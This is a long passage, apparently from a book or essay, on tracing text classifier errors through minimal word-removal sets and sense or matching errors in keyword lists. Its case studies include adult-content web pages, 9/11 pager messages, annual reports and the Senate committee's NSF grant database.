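*Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, a 2014 paper by Martens and Provost, introduced the idea of explaining a text's label by a minimal removal set. They worked with data from a company that helps advertisers keep their ads off web pages with adult content. The owner of a website that loses advertising because of a classifier will want to know why, and the company's staff need an answer shorter than a table of several hundred contributions.

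A page with 100 different words has 4,950 pairs of words, 161,700 sets of three and about 17 trillion sets of ten, which is too many to test them all. Martens and Provost therefore wrote a search program called SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification), which tries the most promising sets first.

SEDC first deletes each word separately and records the new score. A word that changes the label by itself is a minimal removal set. Otherwise, the program takes the word whose removal lowered the score most and deletes it together with each other word. It keeps extending whichever set has lowered the score most. Once it finds a set that changes the label, it skips all larger sets that contain it, since they wouldn't be minimal. A limit on the number of rounds keeps the search from going on too long.

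Martens and Provost proved that, for a linear classifier, the first set SEDC finds is as small as any. Deleting a word lowers the score by the word's contribution, so no $k$ words can lower it more than the $k$ words with the largest contributions. If deleting the top $k-1$ words leaves the score above the threshold but deleting the top $k$ does not, no set of fewer than $k$ words can lower the score enough.

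With the stricter filter, SEDC would delete "free", which leaves a score of 0.2, and then "click", which leaves −1.0. By the theorem, no single word would have been enough. But {free, invoice} and {click, invoice} are just as small, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer {free, click}. A program that prints only the first set it finds would omit "invoice".

The proof also requires that deleting one word leaves the values of the other words unchanged. This held for the web pages because the company multiplied each word's count by a factor for its rarity and did not rescale the result. If a classifier rescales the values, taking the words in order of contribution may not give a smallest set.

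### What the sets showed on real web pages

The data consisted of 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. People had labelled half of the pages as containing adult content. A linear support vector machine, trained on 90% of the pages, labelled 96.2% of the rest correctly.

Martens and Provost compared pages that the classifier had wrongly labelled as adult with pages that it had rightly labelled as adult. They allowed at most 30 words in a set:

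| | False positives | Correctly labelled adult pages |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with a set of at most 30 words | 90.3% | 76.0% |
| Average size of the smallest set | 9.2 words | 15.3 words |
| Average number of smallest sets found | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| Average number of sets found | 35.2 | 25.5 |
| Average time to find the first set | 2.3 seconds | 2.9 seconds |

The mistakes were easier to explain than the correct decisions, probably because wrongly labelled pages tend to score closer to the threshold. This is convenient because people most often want mistakes explained. But a set of nine words is still large for anyone hoping to find the one word responsible. Many pages had no set of 30 words or fewer because they contained too much evidence for the label.

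The table understates how many sets there were, because the program stopped extending its search once it had found ten. However, the sets differ less than their number suggests. For one page, Martens and Provost print three sets of seven words that have six words in common, including "hardcore" and "adult". The seventh word is "ac", "access" or "all". Removing the six shared words brought the score almost to the threshold, and removing any one of several weak words as well was enough to reach it.

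A list of the words with the largest weights would have been a poor substitute for minimal removal sets. The researchers took 100 pages that the classifier had labelled as adult and checked how many had a minimal removal set made up entirely of words on such a list. The list needed more than 2,000 words, about 3% of the vocabulary, to cover half of the pages. "Porn" ranked below more than 700 other words, and "xxx" below more than 10,000. The sets for the 100 pages contained 810 different words, some of them Spanish. A 327-node decision tree built to summarise the classifier also did poorly, agreeing with it on only 87% of pages.

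Some of the false positives had strange explanations. One page lost its adult label when the program removed just "searches" and "airline". Another kept the label until the program had removed "welcome", "searches", "jpg", "investments", "index", "fund" and "domain". These sets identify the words that made the difference, but finding out why such words count towards adult content requires looking at the training pages.

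Other apparent false positives were probably errors in the human labels. The classifier kept labeling one page as adult content until the program had removed 35 words, among them "porn", "explicit" and "nudity". The human label was non-adult, but Martens and Provost concluded that it was probably wrong. The page's score of 1.50, far above the threshold of 0, also suggests this, since the page with "searches" and "airline" scored only 0.12. When a supposed false positive has a large removal set full of words that people would also regard as evidence, it makes sense to check the human label before trying to repair the classifier.

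For false negatives, the search is for words whose removal would add the label. The classifier missed 46 adult pages in the test. All 46 contained words that counted towards adult content, but words with negative weights outweighed them. One page would have received the label without "policy", "gear", "found" and "blog", and another without "watch" and "bikini". The most common words in these sets of removed words were "found", "blog" and "policy".

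A false negative doesn't always have a removal set. If a spam message's only listed word is "invoice", the original mail filter gives it a score of −0.8, and deleting words can't raise that score. The message got through because the list contained too few of its words. Martens and Provost point out that the remedy is to extend the vocabulary. A false positive always has a removal set if the base term is below the threshold, since one can delete every word.

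The researchers repeated the test with a nonlinear support vector machine, which can take combinations of words into account. It was slightly less accurate than the linear one, at 93.3%. The program found sets for about the same share of pages, and they averaged 11.1 words instead of 15.1. But the first set took almost three minutes to find, compared with about four seconds for the linear classifier. The search took longer only because the nonlinear classifier was slower to compute each score, and SEDC has to compute a new score for every set it tries. The first set was also no longer guaranteed to be as small as possible.

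### Messages that nobody would write

Deleting words can produce odd messages. If the dentist wrote "click here to see your invoice", removing "click" leaves "here to see your invoice", which isn't quite English. One might object that a classifier's response to a message nobody would send is weak evidence of how it responds to the real one.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, discuss a version of the objection that when a classifier's output changes after a deletion, the cause might be either the loss of the word or the strangeness of the new input. They reply that there is no such ambiguity for one particular trained classifier, because the change in the input caused the change in the output. A classifier whose training included shortened messages might respond differently, but it would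 be a different classifier.

I think this reply works for word-list classifiers, provided that the claim is only about the classifier.

 

Such a classifier does not record grammar, so a deletion cannot make its input ungrammatical. Any given word is missing from most of its training messages, so a count of zero is normal. In an additive model, deleting "click" lowers the score by 1.2 whether or not the remaining words make sense.

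Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe the claim as causal in a narrow sense. Anyone can change a system's input, run it again and observe the result, which is rarely possible with events in the world. But the result concerns only the system. The filter would have let the dentist's message through without "free", but we can't infer from this whether messages containing "free" are really more likely to be spam.

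Hase and colleagues consider a different objection more serious, at least for neural networks. Programs that explain a neural network often replace a word with a special mask token instead of deleting it. If the network wasn't trained to classify texts containing that token, its output depends partly on the random numbers it started from and on settings that its developers chose. People expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned, so they would misunderstand an explanation produced this way. To fix this, the researchers also train the network on texts with most of their words masked, which reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six data sets.

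Word lists can have a milder form of this problem. If "click" and "here" always occurred together in the training messages, logistic regression would have no basis in those messages for dividing the weight between them. The training method would still divide it somehow, and the label might then depend on "click" alone. That dependence would be real, but it would result partly from the training method and not just from the mail.

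The oddness of shortened messages matters more when someone wants advice on rewording. The dentist can't send a sentence with a word missing and would have to replace "click" with something else, which may have a weight of its own. Several newer methods therefore rewrite the text. *FitCF* (2025) gives an LLM a list of words that may be important and asks it to change the label with as few edits as possible. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) asks an LLM to replace selected words in a review so that the sentiment changes and the sentence still reads coherently.

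These rewritten texts look more natural, but they make it harder to tell which original word caused the mistake. Suppose the dentist replaces "invoice" with a word that has a weight of −0.3. The score falls from 0.8 to −0.2, and the message reaches the inbox. Deleting "invoice" would have lowered the score only to 0.1, leaving the message in the spam folder, so the message got through because of the new word's negative weight. Rewriting is a good way to find a version that gets through, but deletion is better for tracing which of the original words kept the message out of the inbox.

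The choice of replacement can completely change the explanation. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared four rejected loan applicants with the average borrower, all four loans were larger than average. They then compared the applicants with the values expected for similar applicants who were approved. One loan that was $16,122 above the average was only $123 above this expected amount. Loan size disappeared from the explanations for all four applicants, and low income became the main reason. This is less of a problem for words, because absence is a more obvious point of comparison.

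### Later search methods

*A Comparison of Instance-Level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) compares SEDC with two alternatives, LIME-C and SHAP-C, on 13 data sets, three of which contain text. Both alternatives use an attribution method to rank the words by importance, then delete words from the top until the label changes.

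For linear classifiers, the three methods found sets of similar size. This is expected, since ranking words by contribution directly gives a smallest set, and LIME ranks the words of a linear classifier correctly. On posts from internet newsgroups, all three methods needed a median of two words, while a method that picked words largely at random needed 11. SEDC was much faster, with a median of 0.19 seconds on those posts, compared with about three seconds for each of the other two.

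No method was consistently best for nonlinear classifiers. SEDC still found a set for every text it had to explain, but it had trouble with some of the other data. When the classifier guessed people's gender from their Facebook likes, SEDC found a set of acceptable size in 70% of cases and LIME-C did in 94%. Sometimes no single deletion changed the score, so SEDC had nothing to guide its next step and reached its limit of 50 rounds before it found a set.

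Hase and colleagues tested how well different methods found the words that a neural network's confidence depended on, using six text data sets and giving each method the same amount of computing. Popular methods, including LIME, did not consistently beat a random search. Only the researchers' own method did. It starts from several sets of words and improves each one by small changes.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, describe FRED, a program that looks for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the classifier's average confidence by a chosen share (15% by default), whether or not the label changes. It estimates the effect from about 3,000 copies of the text with random words masked or replaced. They proved that for a linear classifier, an idealised version of FRED takes the words with the largest weights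 first, after adjusting for rarity, and never includes a word with a negative weight. SEDC works in essentially the same order.

The FRED paper reports that FRED's explanations are more faithful than those of competing methods, but some of the differences are small. On restaurant reviews, removing the words that FRED selected lowered a neural network's confidence by an average of 0.548, compared with 0.528 for LIME. On film reviews, the averages were 0.249 for FRED and 0.219 for LIME, but FRED removed 6.9% of the text and LIME only 3.8%. Removing more words usually lowers confidence further, so the film review results don't show that FRED chose better words.

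## When a listed word means something else in the message

Suppose the dentist had written "We are free on Tuesday at ten." "Free" is on the filter's list because of free offers, but here it means "available". The filter counted the word once and added 1.6 to the score. Deleting the word would have sent the message to the inbox. Anyone who traces the false positive will therefore correctly name "free", but the cause is the word's meaning in that sentence rather than an error in the calculation.

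In a sense error, the program correctly counts a listed word, but the word doesn't have the sense it was listed for. Graham's "genuine miss" with the word "enter" was a sense error. In a matching error, the program finds a listed string inside another word or a name. A search for "awful" that ignores word boundaries also matches "lawful".

A table of contributions shows both errors the same way, as an entry that matched. A reader can usually recognise a matching error by glancing at the surrounding letters or the full name, but has to understand the sentence to recognise a sense error.

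The US Defense Department made some famous matching errors in early 2025 while removing material about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its websites. *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, 2025) reports that the marked images included photographs of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and of people with the surname Gay. They also included a photograph of biologists recording the weight, size and gender of fish, apparently because "gender" was matched in the wrong sense. MPR News' *The Pentagon's DEI purge* says the department relied largely on a program that searched its sites for dozens of words. The department first denied that it was removing images of the Enola Gay, but later acknowledged that software had led it to take down some important content by mistake.

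### The pager messages of September 11

Counting one word in the wrong sense can distort a whole study if the same message recurs often enough. In 2010, the psychologists Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff published an analysis of messages sent to more than 85,000 American pagers on September 11, 2001. They used the word-counting program LIWC to measure how often words for sadness, anxiety and anger occurred in each half-hour of the day.

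Anger appeared to rise all day. According to a passage of the paper quoted in Pacific Standard's *An Emotional Timeline of Sept. 11, 2001*, it ended almost ten times as high as it began, while sadness and anxiety stayed fairly steady. Back and Küfner said in Mainz University's *Sadness, fear, anger* (2010) that the result surprised them because they had expected a wave of sadness or fear.

Cynthia Pury, a psychologist who studies courage, downloaded the messages to look for signs of it. The Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought* describes how she found the error. She was viewing the messages line by line in a spreadsheet when she noticed one that came up thousands of times. It was a request to reboot a particular computer, and it contained the word "CRITICAL", followed by the date and time. LIWC lists "critical" as an anger word,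 presumably because of its sense in "a critical remark", but in the pager message it meant "urgent".

Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, searched 280,074 text messages for each of LIWC's anger words. Of the 16,624 instances she found, 5,974 (35.9%) were in nearly identical messages to one pager. The first of these messages arrived at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. the pager was receiving an average of 46 every five minutes.

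People sent fewer messages as the day went on, so the reboot requests made up a growing share of the total. In the last five minutes of the data, they were about a sixth of all messages. Since each contained one "anger" word, they alone added about 0.17 to the average number of anger words per message. The other messages sent after the first attack averaged 0.039.

The original researchers counted only the words that LIWC recognised, to keep technical codes from affecting the analysis. This may have made the problem worse. A reboot request contains few ordinary words, so "critical" would have been a large share of the words counted.

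When Pury removed the messages to that one pager, the correlation between the time of day and the number of anger words per message fell from .84 to .20. For the period after the first attack, it was .08. But anger words were still about twice as common after the first attack as in the two hours before it, at 0.039 per message compared with 0.019. So the corrected data are consistent with an increase in anger after the attack, but not with a steady rise through the day. The increase is still uncertain, because Pury removed only one kind of automatic message, and the remaining 10,650 matches may include other words used in a different sense.

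Back, Küfner and Egloff replied in the same journal with *Automatic or the people?* (2011). *Emotions in pagers after 9/11*, an online tutorial that uses the same messages, reports that the steady increase, which it describes as the original paper's main result, disappears when the server messages are removed.

A constant rate of false matches would have done little harm to the trend, as with the frustration list in Claude Code. In the pager data, however, the rate rose from zero to hundreds an hour. More data wouldn't have helped, because it would have included more reboot requests. Pury recommends reading a sample of each listed word's matches in context and looking for repeated false positives.

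### Negative words in annual reports

"Critical" caused so much trouble because one machine kept repeating it. A list can also fail because many of its words have a different meaning or tone in the texts being classified.

Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested a list of negative words from the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary. Finance researchers had been using the list to measure the tone of company documents, although it was developed for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald applied it to 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008, totaling 2.5 billion words.

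Loughran and McDonald expanded the original list from 2,005 words to 4,187 by adding plurals and other forms. They chose each form individually because a program that reduces words to a common root would make matching errors. For example, "odds" isn't the plural of "odd" in the sense of "strange", and "bitters" is a drink.

They concluded that 73.8% of the words that the list counted as negative are not typically negative in a financial document. These were some of the most common, with singular and plural forms added together:

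| Word | Share of all "negative" words | Typical use in an annual report |
|---|---|---|
| cost, costs | 8.12% | what the company spends |
| tax, taxes | 7.06% | what it pays the government |
| expense, expenses | 6.04% | an item in the accounts |
| liability, liabilities | 4.07% | an item in the accounts |
| capital | 3.62% | the company's funding |
| board | 2.13% | the board of directors |
| foreign | 1.68% | operations abroad |
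| vice | 1.52% | a vice-president |

These few words account for about a third of everything the list counted. Some are counted in the wrong sense, such as "vice" in "vice-president". "Tax" means the same in an annual report as anywhere else, but its tone is different there, because every profitable company reports taxes, whereas people who mention them in conversation may be complaining.

Words such as "tax" mostly add noise, since they occur in nearly all reports. Industry-specific words can be more misleading. "Mine" was the most common "negative" word in the reports of coal and precious-metal companies, and it made up more than a quarter of all the negative words in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines Corporation. "Cancer" ranked tenth among pharmaceutical companies, and "crude" seventh among oil companies. A researcher who found that companies with "negative" reports had unusual share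 prices might therefore have found a pattern specific to mining companies.

The 73.8% figure depends on Loughran and McDonald's judgment of which words are typically negative in finance. They did not read every occurrence. Some of the words they rejected are ambiguous rather than harmless. "Decrease" is bad news about revenue but good news about costs, and "risk" is hardly neutral. The share of individual matches that were wrong could therefore be somewhat lower or higher than 73.8%.

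They also built a replacement list of 2,337 negative words by looking at every word that occurred in at least 5% of the reports and considering its most likely use in a financial document. Of these, 1,121 were also on the expanded Harvard list. The new words included "restated", "litigation", "misstatement" and "felony".

To compare the lists, they looked at how share prices moved relative to the market in the four days from the filing of each report. If tone matters to investors, reports with more negative words should go with lower returns. When they sorted the companies into five groups by their proportion of negative words, this pattern was clear with the new list but absent with the Harvard list. Both relationships were very weak for individual reports, however, with correlations of −0.004 for the Harvard list and −0.021 for the new one.

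The difference between the lists largely disappeared when Loughran and McDonald weighted words using a form of tf-idf, because words that appear in almost every report, such as "tax" and "costs", could no longer dominate the total. This weighting reduces the errors from common words without anyone having to identify their senses. It would help less with "mine", which is common in some reports and absent from many others.

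The replacement list also has sense errors. One of its more frequent words is "critical", which misled the pager study. It makes up 0.73% of the negative words in the full reports and 1.63% in the section where managers discuss the company's results. Since the early 2000s, that section has often described the company's "critical accounting policies", where "critical" means important. "Restated" can refer to corrected accounts, which are bad news, or to an "amended and restated" contract, which usually isn't. "Claims" is an ordinary word in an insurance company's report, as "mine" is in a mining company's.

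Usage also changes over time. Between 1994 and 2008, the average share of a report's words that were on the new list rose from about 1.1% to about 1.7%. The rise might reflect worse news, or longer warnings and more cautious lawyers. A fixed threshold that labelled a small share of reports as negative in 1994 would have labelled many more by 2008. Loughran and McDonald also expected managers to avoid any short list of words known to hurt share prices, which is one reason they made theirs long. They accepted that any substantial list will misclassify some words, and thought the real issue was how many.

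### The Senate committee's list of 699 terms

In October 2024, the Republican staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee published a report on grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research. The committee's *New Cruz Investigation Reveals How Biden-Harris Diverted Billions from Scientific Research* announced that 3,483 grants, worth more than $2.05 billion, had gone to "questionable projects that promoted DEI or pushed neo-Marxist perspectives".

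Senator Ted Cruz, who led the investigation, told Undark (2025) that the Biden administration had politicised science and that researchers should spend their time on research. The full database followed in February 2025. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*, Cruz called on Congress to end the politicisation of NSF funding and asked for close scrutiny of the listed grants.

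House Science Committee Democrats published a highly critical reply, but its appendix reprints the Senate staff's own account of their method. The staff searched the project descriptions for 699 words and phrases in five categories: status, social justice, gender, race and environmental justice. They then narrowed down the results:

| Step | Grants left |
|---|---|
| Collect all NSF grants awarded between January 2021 and April 2024 | 32,198 |
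| Remove grants with none of the listed terms | 29,099 |
| Remove grants with only one | 25,981 |
| Remove grants that an Excel formula did not identify as DEI | 12,295 |
| Remove grants with only one listed term | 6,580 |
| Check words with several meanings and remove some grants | 3,514 |
| Read 1,461 grants individually and remove 31 | 3,483 |

Nine out of ten grants contained at least one of the terms. That isn't surprising, because the list includes "status", "institutional", "historically", "barrier" and "female".

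The staff knew that the search would match some words in the wrong sense. They removed grants with only one listed term from the flagged set to spare projects such as studies of the diversity of biomes. The Excel formula matched telling combinations, so it would count "cultural bias" but not "cultural" and "bias" in separate places. After the staff came across research on the diversity of black holes, they also looked for words with several meanings.

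Some sense errors remained. The news organisation ProPublica asked one of the models behind ChatGPT to explain how each grant in the database might fit the committee's themes. Its reporters then read the summaries of many grants, especially those for which the model had found no explanation, and looked for the listed terms. These are some of the words they found:

| Project | Listed term | Meaning in the summary |
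|---|---|---|
| evolution of mint plants | diversify | develop into more varied plants |
| treatment of severe bleeding | victims, trauma | people with gunshot wounds, physical injury |
| sensors for infectious diseases | POC, barrier | point of care, a part of the sensor |
| eye tracking for concussion | traumatic, status | caused by an injury, a patient's condition |

"POC" is on the list as an abbreviation of "people of color". The mint project's summary also contained "female", used in its ordinary sense in a statement that the grant would support a young female scientist. If the summary contained no other listed terms, the project would have passed the single-term filter without "diversify". The outcome would then have depended on both the wrong sense of "diversify" and the correct match on "female".

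The House Democrats also cite physicists who wrote about "energy barriers", a computer scientist who wrote about neural networks that are "biased towards" textures, and an ecologist who wrote about female leopard seals, which are larger than the males. ProPublica and the Democrats both went looking for mistakes, so their examples show that sense errors got through, but not how common they were.

### How many of the grants fitted the label

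In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*, Scott Alexander read the descriptions of 100 randomly chosen grants. He judged that 40 deserved the committee's "woke science" label, 20 were borderline and 40 did not deserve it.

A random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so if Alexander's judgments are right, roughly 1,050 to 1,750 of the 3,483 grants did not fit the label. His judgments are a larger source of uncertainty, because he was the only rater and called the ratings subjective, though he thought most cases were not close. The Senate staff removed only 31 of the 1,461 grants they read individually, or about 2%. Such a large difference probably comes more from what each side meant by the label than from careless reading.

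Few of the 40 false positives in Alexander's sample came from a listed word used in another sense. He estimated that about 90% of the false positives came from a sentence about how the project might help women or minorities, when the research itself was about something else. One project on the security of battery-free devices ended with a plan to promote equitable outcomes for women in computer science through school visits. "Equitable" and "women" are both on the list, and both are used in the sense the list's authors intended, but they don't describe the main subject of the research.

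Alexander suspected that applicants added such sentences to please the NSF under the Biden administration. The House Democrats cite a 2010 law that requires the agency to consider the "broader impacts" of each project. One of the seven goals in that law is to expand participation in science by women and underrepresented groups. Both explanations can be true, since applicants can try to please an agency by addressing a criterion that the law requires. Either way, a program that counts words can't tell a project about minorities in science from a physics project with one sentence about them.

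The single-term filter did not solve this problem. "Underrepresented" and "minorities" are separate entries on the list, so the common phrase "underrepresented minorities" counts as two terms. A description of brain-injury research at Villanova University included that phrase in a sentence about outreach to high-school students. The description also contained "traumatic", as in "traumatic brain injury".

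Some matched words weren't the applicants' own. Dominic Boyer, an anthropologist at Rice University, had a grant to study how rain gardens and similar measures could reduce flooding in Houston. He assumed the committee had flagged it because his team worked with mostly Hispanic, Black and Asian neighbourhoods. ProPublica found that the flagged words may have come from a standard description of the funding programme, which the NSF had written during Donald Trump's first term. The description contained "socioeconomic" and "equal opportunity" and appeared in more than two dozen other grants in the database.

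The House Democrats also found that 14% of the descriptions in the database were duplicates, so one passage could produce many matches, as with the reboot requests. Loughran and McDonald had avoided a similar problem by leaving out the exhibits attached to annual reports. One standard exhibit, in which the chief executive certifies the report, contains "untrue", "omit", "weaknesses" and "fraud" even when the company has done nothing wrong.

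### "As best we can tell"

ProPublica prefaced its explanation of the mint-plant grant with "as best we can tell". The caution was justified, even though the committee had published its list of terms and the grants it flagged.

Anyone could rule out some guesses by checking a description against the list. Alexander noticed that a project on the evolution of beetle horns used "cis-regulatory", which concerns the control of genes, and suggested that "cis" might have counted against it. But the list has "cisgender" and "cisnormative", not "cis" by itself. It does include "diversified" and "promote diversity", which the beetle project's description uses in a biological sense. The word "trans-disciplinary" probably didn't count against another project, because neither "trans" nor "trans-disciplinary" is on the list.

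The list alone doesn't determine the result, however. The staff added over 800,000 variations and combinations of the terms to catch misspellings and different formatting. They did not publish the search program or the Excel formula, name all the ambiguous words they checked, or explain why they removed some grants and kept others. Their account also says they removed grants "without true scientific purpose" from the list of suspect grants, which is presumably the opposite of what they meant.

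Even the rule about single terms is unclear. It might require two different terms or just two occurrences of the same one. In *Weaponized metascience*, the data scientist Hicks (2025) also objects that the staff applied this filter twice, removing 3,118 grants the first time and 5,715 the second, when a second pass should have found nothing left to remove. Hicks suggests a reporting error or a serious mistake in the analysis. A simpler explanation may be that the Excel formula, which was applied between the two passes, discarded some of the matched terms and left some grants with one term instead of two. The published account doesn't mention this, so outsiders can't check it.

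When a description contains several listed terms, it is also harder to trace a mistake to any one of them. One project in Alexander's sample aimed to develop a nasal spray against COVID-19. He attributed its inclusion to a final sentence about attracting "underrepresented minority groups" to research. That sentence contains two listed terms, but the description also calls the spray a "barrier", which is a third. If two terms were enough, the project would have stayed on the list after the removal of any one of the three, as the dentist's message did with the stricter mail filter.

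Nobody outside the committee could delete a word and run the program again, as one could with a mail filter, and part of the procedure was human judgment anyway. The Daily Wire, a news site, published the database with the matching terms in bold, which made it easier to find the candidates. But the bold showed only which terms matched, and a grant's place on the list might have depended on other terms, or on a staff member who read the description and decided to keep it.

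### What the agencies told a court

The Senate report did not cancel any grants, but federal agencies later used keyword searches to decide which grants to end. Researchers at the University of California sued. In June 2025, a federal judge ordered several agencies to restore grants while the case continued, according to *Thakur v. Trump Litigation*, a summary by Farella Braun + Martel, one of the law firms representing the researchers.

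More details came out in July 2026. LAist's *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions* reports that the agencies acknowledged in signed court documents that they searched for words and applied general criteria instead of assessing each grant. The trade publication Higher Ed Dive found that the NSF had taken its terms from the Cruz report and combined them with an internal search tool. The NSF gave the court a list of the grants it had cancelled but didn't specify which terms had triggered each cancellation, so even the researchers who lost their grants could only compare their descriptions with the terms and guess which ones were responsible.

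The National Endowment for the Humanities didn't name the terms either, but it sometimes provided the passage that had led it to flag a grant, according to Higher Ed Dive. A passage is more useful than the term alone for finding a sense error because it shows how the applicant used the word.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) linked some cancellations to particular terms. It ended a study of discrimination and health among older gay men because the title contained "structural racism", and a programme for underrepresented students because of the phrase "workforce diversity". In both cases the words responsible are known, and they meant what the agency took them to mean. The dispute is about whether the government may cancel a grant for that reason, which analysing the words cannot settle.

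The researchers argue that the searches punished them for their viewpoints and violated their right to free speech. The government argues that the First Amendment doesn't apply to grants awarded by competition, according to Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*. LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court turned down the administration's appeal against orders to restore roughly a billion dollars in grants to the university.

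Some of the cancellations may not have depended on a word list. The NIH told the court that the Department of Government Efficiency, a short-lived federal office led by Elon Musk, might have used AI to select grants. If it did, comparing those grants with the published terms could turn up words that seem to explain the cancellations but played no part in them.

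## Errors for which no single word is responsible

Unlike mistakes caused by a listed word used in the wrong sense, some mistakes can't be traced to any single entry in the table of contributions, even when the table is complete and correct. The message may contain no listed words, or harmless words may outweigh the suspicious ones. Many weak words may together cause the error. The meaning may also depend on the order of the words, which the classifier never recorded.

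### No listed word is present

"How could anyone sit through this movie?" is clearly unfavourable, although it contains no unfavourable word. *Thumbs up?* (Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, 2002), an early study of film reviews, gives this example. The researchers asked two graduate students to choose words that signal a good or bad review, then counted the matches of each kind in 1,400 reviews. One student's list of 10 words left 75% of the reviews tied, and the other's list of 17 left 39% tied. Most of the tied reviews contained none of the listed words. The researchers then wrote a list of 14 entries after looking at word frequencies in the reviews, and ties fell to 16%. The new list counted a question mark as unfavourable, so it would have caught the example sentence.

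Suppose a spam message reads "I finally finished my homepage, have a look". The dentist's filter lists none of these words, so the score is the base term, −1.5, and the message reaches the inbox. It would have gone to spam if it had contained "free", or both "click" and "invoice". It would also have gone to spam if the filter had given either "homepage" or "finished" a weight of 1.6, or each of the eight words a weight of 0.2. The message gives no reason to prefer one of these repairs over the others. A high weight for "finished" would be a bad idea only because it would push other people's legitimate mail towards spam.

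A false negative may have kept the label a message gets by default. A false positive, however, must contain words that raised its score from −1.5 to above zero, and anyone with the list can name them.

### Suspicious words are outweighed

*Text Classification* (Andreas, 2020), a set of MIT course slides, shows a harassment detector that gives the message "You're ugly, everyone hates you, and you have no friends" a score of 10.3. Adding the line "you you friends the and Monday happy good !!??" lowers the score to −6.1, so the detector classifies the message as harmless even though "ugly" keeps its full weight. The slide lists weights for only three of the added words, which subtract 0.4 in total, so the other 16 points must come from the rest of the line.

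The 46 adult web pages that Martens and Provost's classifier missed were also of this kind. One can list the words that lowered the score, but often neither the words nor their weights are wrong.

A score near the threshold can mean that a message contained strong evidence on both sides or none at all. SpamBayes computes two probabilities for each message that distinguish these cases. As SpamBayes' *Background Reading* explains, both are high if the message looks a lot like spam and a lot like good mail, and both are low if it resembles nothing in the training data. In either case the final score is near 0.5 and the program marks the message "unsure", as often happens with the first advertising email from a company the user buys from.

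### Weak words add up

Suppose a tennis club's newsletter contains twenty words that nobody would find suspicious, and each adds 0.08 to its score in the dentist's spam filter. Each word raises the odds of spam by only 8%, but together they add 1.6, which brings the score to 0.1, enough for the filter to mark the newsletter as spam. Deleting any two of the words would let it through.

Stronger words can also cause an error together. In *The first trustworthy &lt;wink&gt; GBayes results* (2002), a discussion on the Python developers' mailing list, Peters describes a false positive with a spam probability of .987, a message from an insurance company's employee asking about Python training courses. Eight of the 15 tokens counted towards spam, including "Investment", "regulated" and "received", and all eight came from the signature her employer had attached. Peters found nothing wrong with the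 part she had written herself.

Adding up log-odds can produce a confident result from no information. *Introducing myself*, a message on the SpamBayes mailing list, reports that Graham's formula almost always gives a score near 0 or 1, even when the tokens' probabilities are random. This happens because the sum of 15 such log-odds has a standard deviation of about 7, and a sum of 7 corresponds to a probability of .999.

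### Order and negation

Two texts can differ only in word order. *Automatic Coding for Neonatal Jaundice From Free Text Data Using Ensemble Methods* (2018), a paper on sorting medical notes, gives the example of "negative for cancer, positive for flu" and "positive for cancer, negative for flu". A classifier that looks for cancer using only word counts gives both notes the same label, so it must get one wrong, and changing the weights can only move the mistake to the other note.

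No single weight for "not" can handle negation correctly in every case. Suppose that "good" and "not bad" should count as favourable, and "bad" and "not good" as unfavourable. "Good" must score above the threshold and "not good" must not, so "not" needs a negative weight. But "not bad" must also score above the threshold while "bad" must not, which requires a positive weight.

The effect of "not" depends on the word it applies to, which is called an interaction. If a classifier labels "not good" as favourable, "good" will have the largest contribution, and deleting it may well reverse the label. But "good" has its usual sense and a reasonable weight. The mistake comes from the combination, which has no row in the table. Even "not" may have no row, because many programs delete very common words before counting the rest. According to *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform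 Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024), this step typically removes negations too.

### The mistakes in Graham's own mail

In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) looked for the causes of a newer version of his filter's mistakes. The filter missed four of the roughly 1,750 spam messages he received between 10 December 2002 and 10 January 2003.

Two of the four spams happened to use words that were common in Graham's legitimate mail. The sender of the third chose the words carefully and exploited an insecure program on someone else's website, which gave the message innocent headers. The message had a spam probability of .88, just below the threshold of .9. Graham thought the phrase "Below is the result of your feedback form" would have given it away immediately, but his filter counted only single words. The fourth was a real version of the homepage message, with neutral text and a link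 to an advertisement for a porn site.

In the same month, the filter caught three legitimate messages. Two were newsletters from companies that had just switched to commercial bulk mailers, which made both the headers and the text look more like spam. The third came from someone in Egypt who wrote entirely in capitals. With two from an earlier period, a notice about a delayed order and a party reminder, there were five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages, or .06%. Graham did not trust this figure, partly because the sample was so small. He had also left out several messages that were hard to classify, including two that reached him only because of a typing error in the address.

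Graham treated missed spam as an optimisation problem, but he considered false positives "more like bugs" and called the five messages wrongly marked as spam his bug list. This makes sense, since a false positive can be traced to something in the message.

### A message in capitals

The cause of an error isn't always a particular word. Graham's first filter ignored capitals, while the new one treated "FREE", "Free" and "free" as different tokens. This change caused the new filter to mark a legitimate email from Egypt as spam, because its capitals made it look like a Nigerian spam. Graham concluded that writing in capitals is "really conceptually one feature, not one for each word".

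He didn't print the scores for that message, but Peters had printed those for a similar one a few months earlier. Its author wanted to get into "THIS AUTOCODING THING" and asked where to find software for an IBM 1401, a computer from around 1960. Converted to log-odds, the 15 tokens are:

| Towards spam | | Away from spam | |
|---|---|---|---|
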